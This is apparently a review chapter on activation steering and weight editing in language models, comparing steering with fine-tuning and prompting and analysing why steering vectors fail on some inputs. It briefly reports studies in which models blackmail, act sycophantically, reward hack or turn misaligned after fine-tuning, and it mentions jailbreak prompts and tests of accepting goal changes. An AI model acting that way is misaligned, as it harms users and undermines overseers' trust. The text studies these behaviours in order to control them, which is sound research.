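Most steering studies use models with downloadable weights, but in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic steered the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text varied most, since these probably had little to do with emotion.

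To test preferences, the team listed 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" and turned the results into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

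They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with another would win about 77% of them with the blissful vector or 15% with the hostile one. These shifts are large, but the steering was also strong, with vectors half as long as a typical residual-stream activation added at several layers.

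In the unsteered model, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high preference scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Across the 35 emotions that the team steered, the vectors most closely associated with preference beforehand also changed it most when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85). If steering had merely disturbed the model, there would be little reason for these two measures to agree.

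Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model engages in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They call the patterns "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply the model feels anything. They found that the vectors mostly followed the emotion relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of other people in the conversation, and didn't find a lasting mood.

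Some of the evidence that these vectors represent emotions is weaker than it looks. The stories were supposed to avoid naming the emotion, but a story about grief will still contain words such as "funeral". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors was enough to identify the emotions, even on new topics. Identifying an emotion from a story therefore doesn't show that the model has more than associations between words.

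That criticism doesn't apply to the steering results or to another test in which only a number changed. The "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers when a user claimed to have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000 mg, although the user said they felt great in both cases. This would be hard to explain if the vector were just an average of word vectors.

### One direction shared by several misaligned models

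Steering can also help explain what fine-tuning has changed. Orgad and colleagues found that emergent misalignment depends on some of the same weights, whatever narrow subject the bad advice covered. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found a similar overlap in activations.

Researchers compared a misaligned model's activations with those of the model before fine-tuning and took the average difference as a misalignment direction. They then projected this direction out of the activations while the model ran. This reduced misalignment both in the original misaligned model and in models that had been through different fine-tuning, which suggests that the models had learned to misbehave in a similar way.

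*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the following figures from that study for one misaligned model.

| Where the direction was removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17% |
| From the activations at layer 24 | 4% |
| From the activations at every layer | 0.25% |
| From the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights | 13% |

Removing the direction at every layer eliminated nearly all the misalignment. Removing it only at layer 24 worked less well, probably because later layers could add it back.

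The last row is the most surprising, because most of the misaligned replies remained after Soligo and colleagues edited the LoRA so that it could no longer write directly along the misalignment direction. The LoRA can still write along other directions, which later layers can turn into the misaligned one. Varied weight changes therefore seem to lead to a shared direction in the activations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found the same contrast with a set of directions. Removing the set from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing it from the gradients during fine-tuning didn't prevent it. A direction that works well for controlling a finished model may therefore work poorly for controlling what the model learns.

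### Why a successful vector doesn't show how the model normally works

All these studies show that changing activations along a direction can change behaviour. As with weight edits, this is much weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour, and even weaker evidence that it uses only that direction.

Steering along a direction can change a behaviour even if the model never normally uses that direction. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever a + b is large, where a and b are its activations along two different directions. Increasing a enough will make the model flatter the user, even if a is zero in every ordinary conversation and b causes all the flattery that normally occurs.

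Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. In this example, removing a would change nothing, which would reveal that the model had been using b. But even if removing a direction eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour may also depend on other directions. If flattery depended on a × b instead, removing either one would eliminate it, so each could look like the only direction responsible.

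The misalignment result is stronger than most because it comes from removing a direction, and the same direction also worked in other models. But Soligo and colleagues note that finding one effective direction doesn't rule out a representation with several dimensions. The emotion study's strength is that the directions that changed preferences also correlated with those preferences in the unsteered model. This makes it more likely that the model normally uses these directions, but not that they are the only ones involved.

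Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depended largely on one direction in several chat models, but later work found more than one. Lu and colleagues represent the Assistant character with an axis, but they think the character probably doesn't correspond to a single linear direction. They also think some of it may be stored in the weights without ever appearing explicitly in the activations.

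## How does steering compare with fine-tuning and with prompting?

A steering vector is worth using only if it has some advantage over fine-tuning or over prompting the model for the behaviour. Most of this comparison requires experiments, but some limits of steering follow from algebra.

### What a fixed vector can't copy

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Steering adds a vector v to the result:

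Wx + b + v = Wx + (b + v)

Adding a steering vector v to a layer's output is the same as replacing the layer's bias b with b + v, but only if the vector is added at every token, as a bias is. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) steers only the tokens after the user's prompt, so no change of bias reproduces it exactly.

Changing the weights by a matrix D gives something different:

(W + D)x + b = (Wx + b) + Dx

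The shift Dx varies with the input. For example, if D keeps the first coordinate of a two-number input and sets the second to zero, the input (1, 0) gets the shift (1, 0) and the input (−1, 0) gets the shift (−1, 0). No fixed vector can equal both. The fixed vector with the smallest total squared error is their average, which is zero, and adding zero is the same as not steering.

A fixed vector does much better when the shifts are similar. For the inputs (3, 0) and (1, 0), the same D gives shifts of 3 and 1 along the first coordinate. A fixed shift of 2 misses each by 1, for a total squared error of 2, compared with 10 without steering. In general, a fixed vector can match the average of Dx over the inputs but not the variation around that average.

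A rank-1 LoRA falls between steering and fine-tuning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. How much the input dependence matters has to be tested, but the RL-trained vectors described earlier often came within a few points of full RL, so a fixed shift sometimes provides most of what a task needs.

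### When shifting activations can stand in for fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues worked out how far the similarity goes inside a real MLP. In most current models, the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W₃m, where m = φ(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h).

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Fine-tuning W₁ by a small ΔW₁ changes W₁h by (ΔW₁)h, while shifting the activation by Δh changes W₁h by W₁Δh. To first order (ignoring products of small changes), both changes pass through the rest of the MLP in the same way, and the same holds for W₂. Fine-tuning W₃ adds a further term, (ΔW₃)m, which has no counterpart when the shift comes before the MLP, but a shift after the MLP can account for it.

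This similarity of form doesn't guarantee that some shift will reproduce a given weight change, because one Δh has to reproduce the effect of changing several matrices at once.

Adila and colleagues place their shift later still, after the whole layer has added its results to the residual stream. In the Llama model they examined, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's total output, so a shift to the MLP alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes. At the end of the layer, a perfect shift always exists: the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's. But it differs for every token, and computing it requires the fine-tuned model. They therefore train a small adapter to do the same job:

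h → h + Bφ(Ah)

A and B are thin matrices, as in LoRA, and leaving out φ makes the adapter linear. Gradient descent trains both matrices on the same examples as SFT. Adila and colleagues call this steering, but it is closer to a LoRA on the residual stream than to CAA because it doesn't subtract one prompt's activations from another's. Because the shift depends on h, the adapter can push (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in opposite directions.

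The theory assumes small changes, and it works best if the required shift is close to a linear function of the activation. Adila and colleagues found that non-linear adapters did little better than linear ones in models with at least 1.7 billion weights, which supports the assumption of near-linearity.

Even so, the adapter and fine-tuning can express different functions. Suppose a layer computes x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The layer turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 unchanged. Fine-tuning that doubles F would give 6 and −2. A linear adapter after the layer receives only the sums, 4 and −2, and can only multiply both by the same factor, so it can't produce 6 and −2.

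For this reason, Adila and colleagues also trained a LoRA and an adapter together, constraining them to perpendicular directions. The combination beat a LoRA of roughly the same size in five of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, so the extra flexibility seems to help little in practice.

### Trained interventions against full fine-tuning

In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Adila and colleagues report that their method comes within 0.4% to 1.5% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. A March 2026 preprint reports a gap of 0.2% to 0.9% and also compares the method with two trained interventions from 2024.

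LoFiT selects a few attention heads and trains a vector to add to each one's output. ReFT instead trains a low-rank edit. Its main version replaces an activation's coordinates along a few perpendicular directions with new ones computed from that activation.

The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six tests of common-sense reasoning, mathematics and long lists of operations. The averages are calculated from the accuracies on each test because a few of the differences given in the preprint contain errors.

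| Method | Numbers trained, as a share of the model | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.41–0.45% | −2.1 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT | 0.04% | −6.6 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Adapter after each layer | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| LoFiT | 0.003% | −6.3 | −4.5 | −2.3 |
| One trained vector per layer | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

The adapter did very well for its size, though LoRA beat it on Qwen. Some of the small gaps between methods mean little. On WinoGrande, a two-choice test, Gemma scored between 49% and 52% with full fine-tuning and with every method in the top three rows. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scores are close because none of the methods taught Gemma the task.

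The last row is the closest to ordinary steering, since each vector is the same for every input. On Llama-3.1-8B, fixed trained vectors averaged only about 1.4 points below full fine-tuning, while LoFiT averaged about nine points below it. About 70% of LoFiT's gap came from WinoGrande, where it scored 48.7% and full fine-tuning scored 86.4%. LoFiT did no better than guessing on that test, so its training probably failed there.

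These differences show that a trained shift can be competitive with fine-tuning when both use the same data. Without scores for the untrained models, we can't tell what share of fine-tuning's gain each method achieved. The finding also doesn't extend to vectors made by subtracting prompts.

### AxBench: simple vectors lose to a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make Gemma 2 work a given concept into its replies. Each concept set has 500 concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to apple trees". Each concept has 144 training examples, made up of replies GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and, for contrast, ordinary replies from the unsteered model.

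At test time the model answered instructions unrelated to the concept. A language-model judge gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a reply that fails completely on one measure, such as one that mentions apple trees but ignores the question, gets zero. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the rest.

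Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the scores for the two sets of concepts drawn from layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

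Prompting performed best and needed no training examples. Full fine-tuning came close on the smaller model. Steering with a simple difference between averages, the method CAA uses to make its vectors, did far worse. Most of steering's successes in earlier sections were relative to an unsteered model, which is much easier to outperform.

AxBench's task suits prompting, since any instruction-tuned model is trained to mention what a user asks for. The benchmark is weaker evidence about traits that prompts control badly, such as factual sycophancy. Prompting for these traits also has drawbacks, such as the large drop in Llama's MMLU score under the anti-sycophancy prompt.

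### How later methods closed the gap

Part of the poor result for sparse autoencoders came from choosing the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output, and finds that few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the AxBench score in the 9-billion-weight model. At layer 31, steering with these features outperformed all the other methods that edit activations.

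The training objective also affects how well steering works. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training aims to make the reply with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added, and less likely when the vector's direction is projected out of the activations. RePS scored 0.606 on the smaller model and 0.892 on the larger one, still behind prompting but far ahead of the untrained vectors.

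The researchers found that RePS also kept suppressing a concept under jailbreak prompts that overcame an instruction not to mention it. This is probably because a user's message can contradict an instruction in the prompt but can't switch off an edit to the activations. AxBench's main score doesn't measure this resistance, which matters when the user is trying to defeat the control.

### Prompting as a shift that differs by token

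Heyman and Vandeputte compared prompting and steering more directly by treating a prompt as a steering method. They took a reply the model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran the model on that reply with and without the instruction. The difference in activations at each token is the shift the instruction caused.

If prompting worked like CAA, this shift would have about the same size at every token. Instead, it was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. They built a steering method with the same freedom:

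h → h + α × max(0, w · h + c) × z

The vector z sets the steering direction, while w and c make the strength depend on the activation, so the method can leave many tokens unsteered. Training adjusts all three to make the steered activations resemble those produced by prompting.

The table compares this varying shift with fixed vectors on persona steering. The scores, out of 100, measure how strongly replies expressed the target trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each activation method ran at the strength where its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, because stronger steering could raise a method's score while making the text worse.

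| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying trained shift, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying trained shifts, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

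Letting the strength vary across tokens helped a lot when the method steered one layer, but when it steered every layer, fixed vectors did about as well. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a uniform shift to the tokens that need it. Uniform strength therefore can't be the only reason simple vectors fail. Training them to copy prompting and adding them at every layer improved the scores more than varying the strength did.

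The varying shifts also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one. One drawback on the smaller model was that answers became less relevant.

Format instructions, such as a request for a certain number of sections, were harder. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted and 71.9% with the best activation method. Five of the twelve kinds of instruction contain a detail like "3 sections", which a single trained shift cannot represent. For some other kinds, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, so one direction per layer may be too few.

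Combining prompting and steering worked best. With a prompt and a varying shift to the activations at one layer, Gemma 2 9B followed 93.1% of the instructions. The combination raised Mistral-7B's rate from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its replies became less coherent, and the judge's coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Someone who can edit activations is often deciding whether to add steering to a good prompt, rather than choosing between the two.

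### What happened on Gemini

The strength of the prompting baseline can change between versions of a model. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja saw this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model. They used BiDPO, which trains a vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely than a wrong one and subtracting it does the reverse. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

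On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, training a steering vector on 256 questions raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points. A rank-1 LoRA raised it by 17.8 points but had far more trained parameters. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4 points.

Then Google updated the model. The vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but examples in the prompt now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. The vector was no less effective than before, but the new version was better at learning from examples in its prompt, which the old one had been unusually bad at. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred steered replies now preferred replies from a model with a system prompt.

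Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and call the result "largely negative". They found that an apparent improvement on a second hallucination test came from reversed answer labels, and they came to doubt that multiple-choice TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. The vector may have captured patterns in how the test's wrong answers were written. These problems weaken the evidence for the early success more than for the later failure, because steering and prompting were scored on the same flawed test and prompting did better.

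Newer models generally follow instructions better, so a steering method that beats prompting on an old model needs to be retested on each successor.

### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, applies the idea of contrast pairs to weights. It starts with two copies of a model. Fine-tuning trains one copy to show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other to show its opposite. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a direction in weight space:

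d = θ₊ − θ₋

θ₊ and θ₋ are the full sets of weights after the two runs. Adding a multiple of d to a model's weights should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it.

An older method, the task vector, subtracts the original model from a single fine-tuned copy. But fine-tuning also teaches the copy whatever else its examples share, such as their length and format. Suppose a weight rises by 0.03 in the sycophantic copy and by 0.01 in the opposite one. The average rise, 0.02, probably reflects what the two sets of examples have in common, and each copy's 0.01 difference from that average reflects sycophancy. A task vector contains the full 0.03. Weight steering subtracts the opposite copy from the sycophantic one, which cancels the common part and leaves the two 0.01 differences, for a total of 0.02.

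Weight steering requires two training runs per behaviour, but the resulting shift can vary with the input, as any weight change can. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared weight steering with activation steering and with an edit of their own. They used system prompts to tell Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to show a bad trait, then measured how well each method suppressed it. Lower scores are better.

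| Model and trait | No edit | Activation steering | Task vector | Weight steering | Training-free edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

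Weight steering beat activation steering in every row, but the comparison may put activation steering at a disadvantage. Perin and colleagues chose the strength for each method that best increased a trait while keeping replies coherent, then reversed the sign to reduce the trait. The best strength for adding sycophancy may not be the best for removing it. When used to increase sycophancy in Qwen, the two methods scored almost the same, at 90.5 for activation steering and 91.0 for weight steering.

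Weight steering also sharply lowered scores on some unrelated tests. Suppressing hallucination in Llama cut its accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from 77.1% to 0.3%, and suppressing evil in Qwen cut its accuracy from 78.5% to 15.7%. A score near zero may mean that the model stopped giving answers in the expected form rather than lost the ability to do arithmetic. After the sycophancy edits, GSM8K accuracy rose slightly in both models.

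### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

The last column of the table comes from training-free task vectors, which Perin and colleagues make from an ordinary steering vector. They first subtract average activations in the usual way and scale the result to length 1, giving a direction s. Then they edit a weight matrix W, usually the one that produces the attention part's output:

W′ = W + αsrᵀ

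This is a rank-1 change, so for an input x it adds α(r · x)s to the output.

The method computes r from the singular value decomposition of W. It flips the sign of any input direction that points away from the average input, multiplies each direction by its strength, and adds them up. Suppose W has strengths 3 and 1 along the input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average input is (0.5, −2). The second direction points away from the average input, so its sign is flipped and r = (3, −1). For the average input, r · x = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, which is positive, so the push is in the intended direction.

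The guarantee holds only on average. For example, an input of (0, 2) gives r · x = −2, so the same edit pushes it the opposite way. The length of r equals the overall size of W (√10 in the example), so α = 0.1 always makes the edit a tenth as large as W.

Perin and colleagues tested why their weight edit beat the steering vector it came from. They applied both at the same layer and point, over a range of strengths, and the edit still gave a better trade-off between changing the trait and preserving MMLU accuracy. They conclude that the advantage comes from encoding the change in the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding a fixed vector to a bias also encodes it in the weights and gives the same output as steering with that vector at every token. The edit more likely does better because its strength varies with the input.

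The edits also combine well. Adding together the three edits against evil, hallucination and sycophancy left Llama with scores below 2 on all three traits and 79.2% on GSM8K. Adding three activation vectors left Llama with a hallucination score of 56.2 and lowered its GSM8K score to 55.0%.

The edits also brought improvements outside the kind of conversation used to make them, but these were much smaller. On multiple-choice questions in which the user states a view, the anti-sycophancy edit lowered Llama's rate of sycophantic answers from 95.3% to 92.1% for language-processing research, from 91.2% to 88.2% for philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% for politics. The fall on the original task was from 92 to 15. The edit against evil raised accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 50.1% to 55.5%. Perin and colleagues report these tests only for their own edit, so the results don't show whether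 it transfers better than activation steering.

### Does sparse tuning forget less?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things the new data doesn't cover. In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training only some attention heads limits this. To choose the heads, they briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 examples, measured how much each head's matrices had changed, and picked the 10% that had changed most. They then trained those heads in the original model and froze everything else, including the MLPs.

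They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tenth of UltraChat, a chat dataset, and tested it on general knowledge and school science. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 88.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| Selected 10% of heads | 67.5 | 78.2 |

MMLU scores fell about seven points with the sparse method and 18 with full fine-tuning. But the comparison doesn't include how well each model learned from the conversations, and a method that learns less usually forgets less. An 18-point drop is also large for training on ordinary chats, so gentler full fine-tuning might have caused a smaller one.

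Other results from the same study make it less likely that the selected heads simply learned less. When every method used the complete datasets for mathematics, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions, tuning the selected heads gave an average score of 56.2, compared with 54.7 for full fine-tuning, 54.3 for LoRA and 53.3 for LoFiT. Tuning the heads took 54% as long as full fine-tuning, while LoRA took 60% as long.

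Training the same number of randomly chosen heads gave only 46.6, so the choice of heads clearly mattered here. This doesn't contradict the good results from training random individual weights, which were spread much more evenly over the network than a random tenth of the heads. The sycophancy studies that trained selected heads or MLP units did not compare them with randomly chosen ones.

### What each method costs to use

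The winner depends a lot on the setting, and some narrow wins disappear once one counts the work behind them.

| Setting | Best result | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept to replies | Trained shifts at every layer, slightly ahead of prompting | 72 example replies per concept |
| Expressing a character trait | Trained shifts at every layer, with prompting level or behind | up to 1,000 example replies per trait |
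| Following format instructions | A prompt combined with a trained shift | example replies for each kind of instruction |
| TruthfulQA on the updated Gemini 1.5 | Examples in the prompt, or LoRA | 256 questions with answers |
| Learning a reasoning task | Full fine-tuning, LoRA or an adapter after each layer, usually within two points of one another | a full training set |
| Suppressing a trait that the system prompt requests | Training-free weight edit or weight steering | contrasting replies, plus two training runs for weight steering |

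Prompting needs the least preparation. On AxBench, the method that beat it by 0.045 points on the larger model needed each of 500 concepts to have its own examples and its own training run. That effort makes sense for a behaviour that a company wants in every conversation, but not for a user's one-off request.

Every alternative takes extra work to tune. Adila and colleagues tried five learning rates for each adapter. Activation steering requires choosing a layer and a strength, and Heyman and Vandeputte had to search for the strength that matched a target level of coherence. Prompts also need trial and error, but each attempt takes seconds, and prompting works on hosted models that don't expose their activations.

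Methods that edit the weights (training-free edits, weight steering and merged LoRAs) have the lowest running costs, because they add no work per token and the model runs on ordinary software. A steering vector adds almost no arithmetic but needs software that can change activations during a run. A prompt adds tokens to every request. If each of the 256 TruthfulQA questions took 50 tokens, the examples would add 12,800 tokens, although a provider can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the processed prompt.

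Steering should therefore be compared with a good prompt, which the plain difference-of-averages vector usually doesn't beat. Steering is more worth trying when the behaviour must persist even if users argue against it, when prompting alone isn't enough and a vector can strengthen the effect, or when there is enough data to train the vector. With that much data, LoRA or sparse tuning is usually worth trying too, since either can make changes that vary with the input.

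## Why does a steering vector fail on some inputs and behaviours?

A steering vector can raise the average score on a behaviour while making the behaviour less likely on many individual inputs. Most steering results so far are test-set averages, which hide these failures. Anyone who wants to steer every conversation needs to know how often these failures occur and whether they are predictable.

### Measuring one input at a time

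In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made CAA vectors for 40 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They mostly used two-choice questions written by a language model. One dataset tests whether the model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, and another tests whether it would accept a change that would make its goals neither better nor worse.

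For each question, they calculated a margin:

margin = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the model's score for a token before it converts the scores to probabilities, so the margin is the log-odds of one answer against the other. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the margin at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. If the slope is 2, raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4. If it is negative, steering towards the behaviour makes that behaviour less likely.

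Slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and every dataset had some negative slopes. In several, nearly half were negative. Most slopes for the goal-change questions clustered around one positive value, but those for the reward questions formed two separate groups, so their average describes neither group.

A bad choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the search over all layers on the datasets where steering was weakest, and the best layer stayed the same for almost every dataset.

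### How many inputs move the wrong way?

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 of these behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat at a steering strength of 1. Steering lowered the margin on about a third of all inputs. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives more detail on the same experiments. The table's ranges for groups of behaviours cover seven ways of writing the training prompts.

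| Behaviours | Inputs moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Most reliable single behaviour | 3% |
| Six most steerable | 9.5–22.5% |
| All 36 | 29–43% |
| Six least steerable | about half |
| Least reliable single behaviour | 50% |

A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also lower the margin on about half of the inputs, so the worst vectors are mostly ineffective rather than reversed. The count also ignores the size of each change, so an input can count as a success or a failure even if the model's answer stayed the same.

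The same behaviours tend to be hard to steer in different models. The rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77, and Tan and colleagues found similar agreement with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But all the models answered the same questions, so the cause could be either the behaviours themselves or badly written questions about them.

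These results are broad evidence about multiple-choice questions but much weaker evidence about free text. They cover only vectors made by averaging activation differences, not trained vectors.

### Balancing the answers isn't enough

Tan and colleagues balanced "A" and "B" answers in their training data, and "Yes" and "No" answers, but the vectors still worked better for some answers than others. Steering had a stronger effect when the target answer was "B" on the goal-change questions, and when it was "A" on a dataset about whether the model knows it is a language model. Across datasets, steering usually worked better towards "Yes" than "No".

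How far steering moves the margin between answers can depend on the answer's letter. This differs from models' familiar tendency to prefer one letter, because correcting for that tendency would change the margin before steering but not how far steering moves it. In some datasets, the answer's letter and wording explained much of the variation in steering's effect between inputs. In others, most of the variation remained unexplained, so the vectors may also depend on untested features of the questions.

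### When the training differences disagree

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each of the activation differences averaged to produce it.

In the earlier worked example, the two differences pointed almost the same way. Suppose instead that they are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, and their cosine similarity is −0.6. Their average, the steering vector, is (0.2, 0.4). Its dot product with each difference is

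(0.2, 0.4) · (1, 0) = 0.2

(0.2, 0.4) · (−0.6, 0.8) = −0.12 + 0.32 = 0.2.

Adding the vector therefore moves each case only 0.2 along its own direction, while the full difference is 1. Raising the strength to 5 would supply the full shift, but the added vector would then be (1, 2). In the first case, this moves the activation 1 in the right direction and 2 sideways, and nothing in the training pair supports the sideways change.

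A steering vector could move a new input the wrong way. If the vector were (0.2, 0.4) and the input's own direction were (0.6, −0.8), the vector would move the input by 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.2 along that direction.

Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, many differences were almost perpendicular to the steering vector.

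The steering vector is also shorter when the individual differences point in different directions. Braun divided the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and grows as they cancel out. It was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and more than 4 for the least steerable, so training pairs agree only loosely even for behaviours that steer well. If all the differences in a dataset were equally long, the average cosine between two randomly chosen differences would be about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and less than about 0.06 for the least steerable.

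Conflicting examples produce shorter vectors, and Braun added each vector at its original length, so vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. It is a poor explanation for inputs moving the wrong way, though, because shortening a vector shouldn't reverse its effect.

Braun also found that the lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in easy and hard datasets, so very uneven lengths probably don't explain why steering fails. The distribution of lengths had a single peak in each dataset, but this doesn't rule out two groups of questions with different directions, because vectors that point in opposite directions can have the same length. Such groups might explain the two clusters of slopes that Tan and colleagues found.

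### When the two kinds of example overlap

Braun's second predictor is how well the vector separates examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Braun measured each activation's position along the vector, scaled so that examples with the behaviour average 1 and those without it average −1, then calculated the separation as d′, the measure Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers.

Adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves every activation two units along this scale, which is the distance from the negative average to the positive one. If the positions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.25, d′ is 8, the groups hardly overlap, and the shift takes a typical negative example to where the positive examples are. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is only 1. With bell-shaped groups, about 31% of the negative examples would then be on the positive side of the midpoint before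 the vector is added, so an activation's position would be a poor guide to the behaviour. The same shift would move many negative examples beyond the typical positive example.

Datasets with higher d′ showed larger steering effects, and steering moved fewer of their inputs in the wrong direction. The two predictors are correlated, so they are not independent evidence for the same explanation. Both describe a whole dataset, so they can help someone decide whether a vector is worth trying but don't identify the inputs on which it will fail.

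Braun also trained two standard linear classifiers to find other directions that separate the examples. They separated even the less steerable datasets with almost no overlap. This is weak evidence that averaging misses a better direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data perfectly, even with random labels. A test on new examples would be much more informative.

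### Different training prompts don't solve the problem

If a vector is unreliable because the training prompts don't bring out the behaviour clearly, better prompts should help. Braun and colleagues tested seven kinds of prompt built from three elements: the answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five example questions with answers.

Vectors made with every kind of prompt worked on average, and no kind was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between kinds of prompt. Even so, a behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. Which individual inputs responded well varied much more between kinds of prompt. For some pairs of kinds, inputs that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other.

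More examples probably wouldn't help much either. For most behaviours, a vector made from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500.

Directional agreement does not always predict how well a vector steers. The instruction prompts made the training differences agree much more closely, so that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, but the vectors steered no better. The likely reason is that every example contains the same pair of instructions, whose effect accounts for part of the agreement. High agreement is therefore a good sign only when the pairs have little in common besides the behaviour.

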